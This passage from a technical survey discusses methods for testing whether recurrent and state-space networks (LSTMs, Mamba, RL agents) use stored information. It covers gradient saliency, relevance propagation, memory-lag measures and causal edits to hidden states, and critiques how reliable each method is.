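| Relevance propagation, equal split | $y/2^{k+1}$ at lag $k$ | almost $y$ |

### Vanishing saliency

In a recurrent model, the gradient for an early input has to pass back through every later update:

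$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_T}\, J_T\, J_{T-1} \cdots J_{t+1}\, \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}, \qquad J_i = \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial h_{i-1}}$$

If most of the factors $J_i$ shrink the signal, early inputs have gradients close to zero. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) call this vanishing saliency in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* and argue that LSTM gates don't prevent it. In their approximation, each step multiplies the gradient by $o_t \odot (1 - \tanh^2(c_t)) \odot f_t$. This exaggerates how much the gradient shrinks, because along the cell state each step multiplies it only by the forget gate $f_t$, and the other two factors apply once at the end. With forget gates near 1, gradients could reach many steps back, so the argument needs experimental support.

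Ismail and colleagues trained networks on artificial data with 100 features over 100 steps. The data were random noise, but in one block of features and steps they added 1 for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. They compared each network's gradient map with the true block, using a distance measure on which a perfect map scores 0 and a blank one scores 1.

| Position of the block | LSTM: distance | LSTM: accuracy | With input-cell attention: distance | With input-cell attention: accuracy |
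|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0 to 30 | 1.006 | 53.4% | 0.914 | 100% |
| Steps 30 to 70 | 1.003 | 98.6% | 0.891 | 100% |
| Steps 70 to 100 | 0.985 | 100% | 0.903 | 100% |

The LSTM's result for the early block is uninformative because the network was barely better than guessing, so it made little use of the block. The middle block is a clearer test because the network could reach 98.6% accuracy only by using steps 30 to 70. Its gradient map still highlighted only the last few steps and was no better than a blank map.

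Ismail and colleagues propose input-cell attention as a remedy. At each step, the LSTM receives weighted averages of all inputs so far instead of the current input alone, which gives the gradient a direct path to every earlier step. The maps improved but were still closer to blank than to the true block. A network with access to all its earlier inputs also no longer depends on a fixed-size state, so we can't assume its map explains a plain LSTM. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) repeated the test and found the same bias toward late steps. The bias disappeared under a modified training procedure, but we can't assume that result applies to an LSTM trained the usual way.

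A test on brain scans provides better evidence about the plain LSTM. The networks had to identify which task a person was performing from a recording of the task and the rest period that followed. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so it contained nothing useful, yet more than 70% of the features with the largest LSTM gradients came from it. Removing the tenth of features ranked highest by the LSTM's own gradients lowered its accuracy by 2%, while removing those ranked highest by the attention network's gradients lowered it by 6%. The plain LSTM therefore relied on features that were not ranked highest by its own gradients.

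A small gradient can indicate good memory. Suppose a network stores the cube's position as one of three stable patterns and corrects small disturbances at every step. A slight change in the early camera image then doesn't affect the choice of cup, so the gradient is close to zero. Showing the cube under another cup would still change the choice, and a decoder could read the position from the state without error.

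### Relevance propagation on LSTMs

Arras and colleagues first tried their gate rule on an LSTM that rated sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They compared it with squared gradients, which have no sign and so can't separate words that support a rating from words that count against it. For the rating "very positive", the words with the largest squared gradients included "mournfully" and "lackadaisical", while those with the highest relevance included "charm" and "polished". The relevance of "not" counted towards "very negative" before a word of praise and against it before a word like "horrible".

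In 2019, Arras and colleagues tested several attribution methods by deleting up to five words from each of 1,849 sentences. When they deleted the most relevant words first from sentences the network had rated correctly, accuracy fell fastest with occlusion, relevance propagation under their gate rule, and contextual decomposition, which splits the network's activations into parts. Gradient times input came next, followed by the plain gradient. Relevance propagation with other gate rules, including an equal split, was almost no better than deleting words at random. Occlusion had an advantage because it ranks words by almost the same operation the test performs.

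Arras and colleagues also trained LSTMs with a single memory cell to add or subtract two marked numbers in a longer sequence. For addition, the same three methods and gradient times input gave each number a relevance almost perfectly correlated with its value. For subtraction, only gradient times input and the gate rule worked. Occlusion may have failed because erasing the first number can make the network treat the second as the first. The gate rule did worse when the LSTM had more memory cells. They suggest this is because the gates then also store the numbers.

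In another example, the gate rule missed an important event. An agent collects coins, but they count only after it has found a moneybag. An LSTM learned to predict the total reward by opening its input gate once the moneybag had appeared. The moneybag affected the prediction only through the gate, so it received no relevance under the gate rule. It did receive relevance when part of the relevance passed through the gate, even though the equal split had done badly on film reviews. The right rule therefore depends on how the network has learned to use its gates, which researchers usually don't know in advance.

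The rule has a second weakness, which it shares with the product of the forget gates. In a simplified LSTM whose candidate depends only on the current input, an earlier input's relevance is proportional to what those gates have left of it in the cell state, so early inputs receive almost nothing unless the gates stay close to 1. Arras and colleagues therefore propose changing the LSTM itself:

$$
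\begin{aligned}
z_t &= a_g\, \sigma(W_z x_t + b_z)\\
i_t &= \sigma(U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
c_t &= i_t \odot z_t + c_{t-1}\\
h_t &= a_h \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $a_g$ and $a_h$ are fixed positive numbers. This version has no forget gate, so the cell state keeps everything. The candidate is always positive, so contributions can't cancel, and negative biases stop the cell state from drifting upwards. New inputs enter only through the candidate, and the input gate depends only on the network's earlier output. Another version keeps an output gate, and the simplest has no gates. Arras and colleagues used the version shown here for the coin task. They expect it to solve the same problems as a standard LSTM, perhaps with more memory cells, but they did not compare their accuracy. A network that can't erase anything seems poorly suited to a task like the cup shuffle, where the position has to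 be updated at every swap.

### Relevance in Mamba

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues adapted relevance propagation to Mamba by treating the matrices $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ as constants during the backward pass, although they depend on the input. Where a block multiplies the layer's output by a gate, they halved the relevance because the multiplication would otherwise double it. The relevance of the inputs then added up to roughly the model's output, which it did not with gradient times input. They report that their method outperformed gradient-based and attention-based methods on text and images.

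Treating the matrices as constants has the same limitation as the gate rule. When Yarden and colleagues put the word "target" before the correct phonebook entry, the word helped by changing the step sizes at the digits that followed. A method that treats the step sizes as constants assigns the word no relevance for this effect.

*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) traces a video classifier's decisions back to individual pieces of each frame. Given the model's step sizes and matrices, the state that the classifier reads splits exactly into one term for each piece. However, Trędowicz and colleagues had to approximate each term's effect on the score. The classifier normalises its input, so a term that only increases the input's magnitude doesn't change the score, and later layers transform what earlier ones add.

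The order in which a model reads its inputs can also distort the results. The model that Trędowicz and colleagues studied reads the video backwards in one of its two passes and gives its answer at the end of that pass, immediately after reading the first frame. A bias towards recent inputs would therefore favour the beginning of the video. To reduce this bias, Trędowicz and colleagues divide each frame's score by the square root of a measure of how much any content at that position could have reached the answer.

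### How far back a policy's decisions reach

For an agent that acts over many steps, researchers may want to know how far back its decisions depend on what it observed. Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin (2016), in *Memory Lens*, estimate this from behaviour alone. Let $A_t$ be the action, $X_t$ the current observation, and $Z_{t-i}$ everything that happened $i$ steps earlier: the observation, action and reward. Their measure is

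$$M_i = I(A_t; Z_{t-i} \mid X_t, Z_{t-1}, \dots, Z_{t-i+1})$$

This is the number of bits that step $t-i$ adds about the action, given everything since. If any of these values is above zero for $i \ge 1$, the agent must have some memory. Dann and colleagues prove that any agent that behaves this way needs at least as many bits of memory as the sum of these values.

Suppose the product network acts only once, after the twentieth input. The last nineteen inputs alone provide no information about the product, but adding the first input determines it. $M_i$ is therefore one bit at the longest lag and zero at every other lag. The total is correct, since a running product needs one bit of memory. But the values at each lag are a misleading guide to which inputs matter, because they attribute all the information to the first input when all twenty are equally important.

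Dann and colleagues applied the method to agents for 49 Atari games, using 10,000 recorded games for each agent. They counted a value only if it exceeded 95% of the values obtained with randomly redrawn actions. The agents' use of earlier frames differed sharply from game to game. However, these agents received the last four frames directly and had no recurrent state. Longer histories would be hard to study this way because the estimate requires the same histories to occur many times.

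Gradients don't have this restriction. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues average the size of the gradients from each observation to all later actions in a window of $T$ steps, then compute a weighted average distance, which they call temporal range:

$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,(T-t)}{\sum_t w_t}, \qquad w_t = \frac{1}{T-t} \sum_{s=t+1}^{T} \left\lVert \frac{\partial y_s}{\partial x_t} \right\rVert$$

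If the agent acts only at the end of the window and copies the observation from $k$ steps before, $\hat{\rho}$ equals $k$. But their agents acted at every step, and the formula counts an observation's distance from the end of the window, even if the action it influenced came much earlier. With their window of 32 steps, an agent that perfectly copied the previous observation at every step would score

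$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{31}{1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{31}} \approx 7.7$$

The measure rises with the required lag, but it isn't a number of steps. An agent that perfectly copied the observation from ten steps before would score about 18.4. The GRU agents in the study scored 8.4 and 12.2 on these two tasks. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute overestimates in some architectures to slowly changing parts of the state, but the formula also accounts for part of the error.

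They also checked the measure by rebuilding the state of larger agents from only the most recent observations. With about $\hat{\rho} + 1$ observations, the agents did at least as well as with their full history. With half as many, the score on the ten-step task inevitably fell, from 0.98 to 0.05, because nine observations can't include one from ten steps before. On the three-step task, the score fell from 0.97 to 0.84 even though the shorter window included the necessary observation, so some of the loss comes from the unfamiliar way of building the state.

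Agents may also respond to old observations that they don't need. In *POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) built each game in two versions, one that shows the whole situation and one that hides part of it. They measured each past observation's share of the total gradient of the agent's estimates of future reward, which they call recall density. In the fully visible versions, the gradients were spread over the entire episode, even though the latest observation is enough and the networks had a connection that bypassed the memory. Because recall density is a share, it doesn't show whether the old observations had a large absolute effect. Old observations could also raise or lower the reward estimates for all actions together, without changing which action the agent prefers.

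Wang and colleagues recorded a game, added random noise to one old observation and reran the network on the otherwise identical sequence. In a simple pole-balancing game, the noise changed the preferred action up to 50 steps later. After 100 steps, it still changed the reward estimates, though in that example not the action. The test, which they describe as a proof of concept, shows that old observations can affect later choices. But the noise was unlike anything in training, so ordinary differences between observations may have much less effect.

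An input can influence a prediction without improving it. In the word-completion networks that Madsen studied, when the LSTM had seen only the first letter of "schools", its gradients extended across almost the entire preceding text, but its suggestions were far from correct and had little to do with those earlier words.

### How well attributions predict the effect of changes

Researchers call an attribution faithful if it reflects what the model relied on, and they usually test this by changing inputs and observing the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) adds the requirement that the changed inputs resemble ones from the model's training. By this definition, gradients are unfaithful because they describe the effects of tiny changes, while the tests make large ones. Occlusion is often unfaithful because the model has never received a sequence with a part missing.

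Recent tests don't agree on a best method. In *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (2026), integrated gradients were among the most faithful methods, while tracing attention weights gave results that ranged from good to the reverse of the truth. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026), attention weights scored higher than integrated gradients, but on a different measure, which was how much an attribution map helped a second model predict the first model's output. Most of the models in both studies were transformers, so the rankings may not hold for recurrent models.

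Attribution methods can be equally faithful and still give different explanations. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compared gradients, integrated gradients and a related method on networks that plan delivery routes. Changing the input that each method ranked highest reversed the decision about equally often (the rates differed by at most 0.02), but the methods differed on which kinds of features mattered most. A good score on this test therefore doesn't justify treating one method's attributions as the explanation.

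### Attribution compared with reconstruction

Attribution results depend on which output is being explained. In the maze with the treasure, attribution for a move in the corridor should assign almost no importance to the first observation, even though a decoder can recover the treasure's location from the state. Attribution for the move at the crossroads should assign that observation high importance. A researcher who looked only at moves in the corridor would wrongly conclude that the agent did not use its memory.

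Attribution also doesn't show how a model stores past inputs. Suppose one network keeps a running product of twenty inputs, while another stores all twenty and multiplies them at the end. Both compute the same output from the same inputs, so gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion give identical results. A decoder can distinguish the two networks, because just before the final multiplication it can rebuild every input from the second network's state but none from the first's. Relevance propagation follows each network's internal steps, so its scores may differ between the two, but they don't show what either network stores.

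In *State Gradients for RNN Memory Analysis*, Verwimp, Van hamme and colleagues took gradients of an LSTM language model's cell state, instead of its output, with respect to the word a given number of steps back, and averaged them. The influence of a word fell sharply over about five words, but some remained after more than 20. Pronouns had the largest immediate effect on the state, followed by nouns and verbs. Like a decoder, this method describes the state whether or not the model uses it, but it measures how sensitive the state is to a word rather than how well the word can be recovered. For example, the three stable patterns for the cube's position would give gradients near zero but a perfect reconstruction.

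Even together, decoding the state and replacing inputs don't establish that the model uses the decoded information. Suppose a decoder recovers the cube's first position from the state, and replacing the early camera image changes which cup the arm lifts. The state then contains the position, and the model uses the image. But the image may have affected the choice through something else in the state, such as a record of the swaps, while the copy of the position that the decoder found had no effect.

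## Testing use by changing the state

The most direct way to test whether the model uses a decoded copy of the cube's position is to change that copy, leave the rest of the state alone and let the run continue. If the arm then lifts the cup that matches the altered copy, the model uses what the decoder found. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an early version of this test, amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues published in 2021. They removed the information that a probe had found in a model and measured how the model's behaviour changed. The probe's accuracy did not reliably indicate how much the task depended on that information.

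### From a decoder to an edit

Suppose a linear decoder reads the item from the state $h$ as $w^{\top}h$, where the weight vector $w$ has length 1. The test then takes six steps:

1. Choose a step at which the model no longer receives the item as input, and save the state $h$.
2. Edit the state along $w$. Either erase the item or replace it with its value from a donor run, a second run in which the item was different.
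3. Run the decoder on the edited state to check that the edit worked. After erasing, also train a new decoder on edited states, because the old one may have missed other traces of the item.
4. Let the model continue from the edited state and record its decision.
5. Repeat the test with changes of the same length in random directions.
6. Repeat it with the donor's entire state.

With $h^{*}$ for the donor's state and $m$ for the average of $w^{\top}h$ over many runs, the two edits are

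$$h_{\text{erased}} = h - (w^{\top}h - m)\,w, \qquad h_{\text{replaced}} = h - (w^{\top}h - w^{\top}h^{*})\,w$$

A decoder that classifies the state as one of several cups has a weight vector for each cup, and the edit has to take all of them into account. A nonlinear decoder has no fixed direction to edit along, so one can instead search for the smallest change to the state that makes the decoder predict a different cup.

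Replacing is more informative than erasing because a successful replacement should send the arm to the donor's cup, while damage to the state may send it to any of the wrong cups. The donor run should have the same cups and swaps as the original and differ only in the item.

The random changes need to be as large as the edit, because the size of a change alone can ruin a model's output. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, give an extreme example from Mamba-2, where a single coordinate accounts for about 85% of the squared length of the token representations. When they removed that coordinate, the model got none of 37 previously correct answers right, but we can't infer from this what content the coordinate stored.

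Removing the same number of random directions is a weaker control, since a random direction in a large state usually contains very little. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* used this control, but the weakness matters less there because removing the decoded directions had about as little effect as removing random ones.

| Result | What it means |
|---|---|
| Replacing the item often produces the donor's decision, and random changes rarely do | The model uses the edited part of the state |
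| The edit changes decisions about as often as random changes do | The test provides no evidence of use |
| Only replacing the entire state changes the decision | The decision depends on the state, but not on this part alone |
| Replacing the entire state changes nothing | The decision doesn't depend on anything that differs between the two states |

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. They trained linear probes to predict the network's future moves from its hidden state. By using the probes to edit that state, they could control the moves that followed. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, located the network's plan in particular channels of the state. Each channel stands for one direction, and a high value at a square means that the network will push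 a box on that square in that direction. The decoded plan is a hidden feature, and the edits show that the network acts on it.

### Shrinking an Atari agent's memory by 1%

An early test changed the state without a decoder. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, studied agents that receive one frame at a time and pass it through convolutional layers to an LSTM with 256 units. They mainly blurred small patches of the current frame and measured how much the action scores $y$ changed:

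$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert y - y' \rVert^2$$

Here $y'$ contains the scores after the change. To study memory, they shrank the LSTM's cell state by 1% instead of blurring the frame. In Pong and Breakout, the scores changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. The pattern in Space Invaders was less clear.

The result for the two ball games is plausible, because a single frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving. But Greydanus and colleagues call the results preliminary and caution that the agent may be most sensitive at that moment to any disturbance. One could check this by shrinking the vector computed from the current frame by 1%. If that also had its largest effect at the same moment, the timing would not be specific to memory.

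Such a small change also measures little more than a gradient. To a close approximation, shrinking the cell state $c$ by 1% changes each score by

$$-0.01 \sum_j c_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial c_j}$$

Like the gradient, the test can therefore miss an item that the network stores as a stable pattern. The shrinking also removes no information, since a decoder can divide by 0.99 and recover everything it could before. The test can show when the action is sensitive to the cell state as a whole, but not which past inputs the agent uses.

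### Clearing, freezing and swapping a robot's memory

In November 2026, Park and colleagues made much larger changes to the memory of their robot system. They kept the model's weights fixed and ran the same 800 test episodes, 50 for each of 16 tasks, under every condition. They cleared the state, swapped it with another episode's, and tried two changes that affect only some of the past. In the frozen condition, the state kept the demonstration video that precedes many tasks but received no frames from the robot's own actions. In the opposite condition, they left the demonstration out of the state.

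The tasks fall into four groups: counting repeated actions, keeping track of hidden objects (which includes the cup shuffle), identifying an object from earlier events, and imitating a demonstration. The success rates in percent were:

| State | All | Counting | Hidden objects | Earlier events | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 57.3 | 67.0 | 49.5 | 65.3 | 47.5 |
| Cleared, then rebuilt from eight frames | 26.8 | 16.0 | 39.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
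| Frozen after the demonstration | 39.5 | 13.0 | 42.0 | 57.0 | 46.0 |
| Demonstration left out | 33.9 | 68.5 | 21.5 | 35.0 | 10.5 |
| Swapped with another episode | 36.6 | 42.0 | 45.0 | 28.0 | 31.5 |
| Model trained without memory | 38.2 | 41.5 | 38.5 | 38.0 | 35.0 |

The imitation tasks provide the best evidence that the model uses particular past inputs. Freezing the state hardly affected performance, so tampering with the state doesn't by itself ruin the model. Leaving out the demonstration cut success from 47.5% to 10.5%. The decisions in these tasks therefore depend on the demonstration but very little on the frames after it.

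In the counting tasks, freezing the state reduced success from 67.0% to 13.0%, below the 41.5% of a model trained without memory. A frozen state contains no record of the repetitions so far, which presumably causes errors in a model that has learned to rely on one. The gap between 67.0% and 41.5% is therefore a better estimate of how much memory helps with counting. These tasks have no demonstration, so the rise from 67.0% to 68.5% in the test that omits it gives an idea of the variation between runs.

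Of these tests, the swap comes closest to replacing an item, because the new state comes from a real episode of the same task at the corresponding point. Overall, 187 episodes succeeded only with their own state and 25 only with the swapped one, a difference far too large to be chance. On the hidden-object tasks, success fell only from 49.5% to 45.0%, or about nine episodes in 200, which could easily be chance. If the arm had relied on the state for the hidden object's position, a state from another episode should often have sent it to the wrong container. But leaving out the demonstration cut success on these tasks to 21.5%, so the early frames matter. The two results are hard to reconcile without separate figures for each task. For the cup shuffle, the evidence that the model relies on a position stored in its state is weaker than the overall figures suggest.

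Park and colleagues also measured how the model's reliance on the state grows over time. During the first 6.4 seconds after the video, when attention still covers its end, the model chose the correct subgoal in at least 94.0% of decisions, even with a frozen state. Between 51 and 65 seconds after the video, it was right in 70.6% of decisions with the full state, 50.6% with the frozen state and 30.6% with the cleared state. Frames from both the demonstration and the robot's own actions therefore contributed to the later decisions.

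Most of this reliance came from training on questions about past events. When attention covered only the current frame, the trained model scored 91.1% on such questions with its state and 33.7% without it. The public model it was trained from scored 35.7% with its state and 31.2% without it, although its state was the same size.

Each of these changes replaced or withheld information throughout a state of about 12.6 million numbers, and Park and colleagues did not test random changes of the same size. The tests can therefore show which frames matter to which tasks, but not where or in what form the state stores them.

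### Single writes and small circuits

Other researchers have intervened on much smaller parts of a model. In Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, each token writes to the state by adding a matrix. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) trained an autoencoder to rebuild these writes from a set of simple learned matrices, then replaced a write with the matching learned matrix and let the model continue. At 92.4% of the positions tested, the replacement kept the model's predictions closer to the original ones than deleting the write did.

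This test scores a reconstruction by its effect on the output, so it doesn't penalize errors that leave the output unchanged. But a reconstruction can easily beat a baseline that leaves the write out. Inserting a random matrix of the same size and shape would show whether the particular content matters.

In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka (2025) looked for the parts of DreamerV3 that store memory and act on it. This agent learns a recurrent model of its environment and trains its policy on episodes generated by that model. Sobotka used gradient descent to find subnetworks, or circuits, that could do the task alone. Some kept full performance with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters. Edits guided by these circuits changed the agent's behaviour as intended 90% of the time on average.

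The success of the edits is good evidence that the circuits can control behaviour, but weaker evidence that the intact agent relies on them, because the agent may normally use a different subnetwork for the same task. Sobotka also found that keeping only the circuit's parameters could improve an agent that had not finished training. Choosing which parameters to keep can therefore add ability, much as training does, so a circuit found this way may partly be a product of the search. Removing the circuit from the full network, and comparing the effect with that of removing the same number of other parameters, would test more directly whether the agent relies on it.

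### Readable and used information in Mamba

A Mamba model passes information along two routes: the recurrent state, which runs from token to token, and the residual stream, the representation of the current token that each layer reads and adds to. Wang and Reid compared what they could read from each. Instead of training a decoder, they measured how the final layer responds, on average, to small changes in the state of an earlier layer:

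$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial z}{\partial h}\right], \qquad r = J h$$

Here $z$ is the sum of the final layer's activations at the current and later tokens. The model's output layer then turns $r$ into a ranking of words. Wang and Reid call this a Jacobian lens, and built a similar one for the residual stream.

The lenses were tested on prompts that require an intermediate concept. One prompt asks which country borders the state where the Space Needle is, so the model needs to infer Seattle from the landmark without reading the city's name. In one layer of Mamba-2, the state lens ranked "Seattle" first from the word "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 in every layer while the model read "its northern border", then returned to first place at the end. However, for a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May"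 never entered the state lens's top 100, even though the model correctly answered 5.

On a score from 0 to 1 for how highly the lens ranked the right concept in its best layer, the state did better than the residual stream in all six types of task:

| Task, Mamba-2 | Residual stream | Recurrent state |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with several steps | 0.475 | 0.557 |
| Translation between languages | 0.362 | 0.615 |
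| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 |
| Correcting typing errors | 0.303 | 0.706 |

Scrambling the order of the state's entries before reading it lowered the score on multi-step questions to 0.021. The concepts are therefore readable from the state and don't come from the lens alone.

To test whether Mamba-2 needs this readable content, Wang and Reid removed up to ten lens directions from the state at each token, in 33 of the model's 64 layers. They chose the directions that best described the state in the unedited run. All 37 previously correct answers stayed correct. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval for the share that stays correct is 90.6% to 100%, so the removal might still affect a small share of answers.

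Adding content along lens directions, however, had a large effect. In another test, the model had to name a member of a category, such as a country, and Wang and Reid edited the state from one member towards another. The new word reached the model's top five predictions in 258 of 335 trials, and in none when they reversed the direction of the edit. With a much smaller edit of fixed size, the new word reached the top five in only 49 trials but moved up the ranking in 332, while random directions produced no successes.

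Later layers can therefore respond to these directions, even though the model did not need what the state already contained along them for the 37 answers. The model may have taken the concept from the residual stream or from other directions in the state, since these ten are a tiny part of the state. The removal test therefore does not show that the model never uses the readable content along these directions.

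Changing a word in the output is also easier than changing the reasoning behind an answer. If an edit replaces Brazil with Mexico as the intermediate concept in a question about language, the answer should become "Spanish". One kind of edit to the state produced the required answer in 19 of 90 cases in Mamba-3 and 7 of 90 in Mamba-1, compared with 1 of 90 for random directions. In Mamba-2, a similar edit did no better than chance. So Mamba-3 uses the readable content in its reasoning for at least some questions. In many of the failures, the model output the new concept itself, such as "Newton" instead of "Isaac" after an edit from Einstein to Newton in a question about first names.

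Yarden and colleagues asked why Mamba-2 often fails to retrieve a phonebook entry. Both the model and their linear probes on its recurrent state did worse without the word "target" before the right entry. They conclude that the model fails because it stores the entry poorly, rather than because it has trouble reading it out.

A linear probe alone can't show that the failures come from poor storage, because it may miss information stored in a more complicated form. Scaling up the step sizes at the right number's digits gave near-perfect accuracy, which is stronger evidence. The steps that later read the state were unchanged, so they can evidently retrieve the number once the model has stored it well. But storing the number more strongly might also compensate for weak reading, so reading may still contribute to the failures.

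Yarden and colleagues did find information that the model failed to use, but in the token representations. When they repeated the gate swap with more and more layers, starting from the first, most of the gain in accuracy came from the early and middle layers. In some of these layers, the model had already identified the right entry, but its gates hardly reflected this. The model would have retrieved more numbers if its gates had used the information it already had. Neither Mamba study shows that the model also fails to use information in its recurrent state.

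### Why an edit can mislead

A decoder can recover an item perfectly from a direction that the model doesn't read, even when the model uses the item. Suppose a state has two cells. The first holds $u+v$, the second holds $v$, and the output is their sum, $u+2v$. The decoder recovers $u$ by subtracting the second cell from the first. Erasing sets the state's component along the decoder's direction to its average, assumed here to be zero, which leaves $u/2+v$ in both cells. Their sum is still $u+2v$, so the output doesn't change, even though it depends on $u$. A new decoder is needed after erasing to detect what remains of $u$. If $u$ and $v$ are independent with variance 1, a new linear decoder trained on the edited states still recovers 20% of the variance of $u$.

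Copies can cause the same false negative. If the state holds two copies of the cube's position and either is enough to choose the cup, erasing one has no effect on the choice. Researchers can keep training decoders and erasing what they find until no decoder can recover the position, but each round changes the state further and is more likely to disrupt the model in general. In a hybrid model, the attention layers may also hold a copy, which editing the state would not remove.

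An edit can also produce a state that the model never encounters in ordinary use. If the state records both the cube's current position and the swaps that led there, changing only the position makes the two contradict each other. The model's choice then shows how it handles the contradiction, which may differ from how it normally chooses. Replacing the whole state with a donor's avoids this contradiction, but the new state can still conflict with recent inputs. Wang and Reid found that edits can also interfere with each other. One type of edit to Mamba-3 produced the required answer in 16 of 90 cases when applied to the state alone, but in none when also applied to the residual stream.

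### Three small networks compared

The small networks from earlier sections show how far the methods can disagree even when the correct answer is known. The first network stores $u$ and $v$ in two cells but reads only the cell with $u$. The second keeps a running product of twenty inputs. The third stores and reads only $u$, which has a correlation of 0.9 with $v$. For the gates, we assume that the first and third networks use LSTM cells with a forget gate of 1 and open their input gates only for what they store.

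| Input | Reconstruction | Gates | Attribution | Change to the state | Does the network use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ in the two-cell network | Perfect | Stored and kept | Matters | Changes the output | Yes |
| $v$ in the two-cell network | Perfect | Stored and kept | No effect | No effect | No |
| One of twenty inputs in the product | No better than chance | Not defined | Matters, but some methods give zero | Reverses the output | Yes |
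| $v$ in the network that stores only $u$ | 81% of variance | Not stored | No effect | Changes the output, unless the donor has the same $u$ | No |

In the two-cell network, reconstruction and gates are misleading about $v$ because both describe only what the network stores. The difference between $u$ and $v$ is in the output weights, which neither method includes. Attribution and changes to the state reflect those weights because both measure effects on the output.

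When a model computes the product of its inputs, the inputs can't be reconstructed from its state because the state holds the running product rather than the separate inputs. Some attribution methods also give an input a score of zero because of their propagation rule or baseline. To test whether the model uses one of the first ten inputs, one can stop it after step 10 and insert the state from a run in which that input had the opposite sign. The output then changes sign. If the other run differs in more than one of the first ten inputs, the number of differences must be odd, since two changed signs cancel out. A researcher who tests only the inputs a decoder recovers would miss this test, but decoding the running product would lead to it.

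The correlated input is the most misleading case because editing the state appears to confirm the decoder's result. The decoder estimates $v$ from the cell that holds $u$, so an edit along the decoder's direction changes $u$ and therefore the output. A random change would not expose the mistake, since the output does depend on the edited cell. Swapping in the state from another ordinary run has the same flaw, because runs that differ in $v$ usually differ in $u$ too. To separate the two, the researcher has to construct a donor run by changing $v$ in the original sequence and keeping $u$ fixed. The donor run's state is then the same as the original, so swapping it in leaves the output unchanged.
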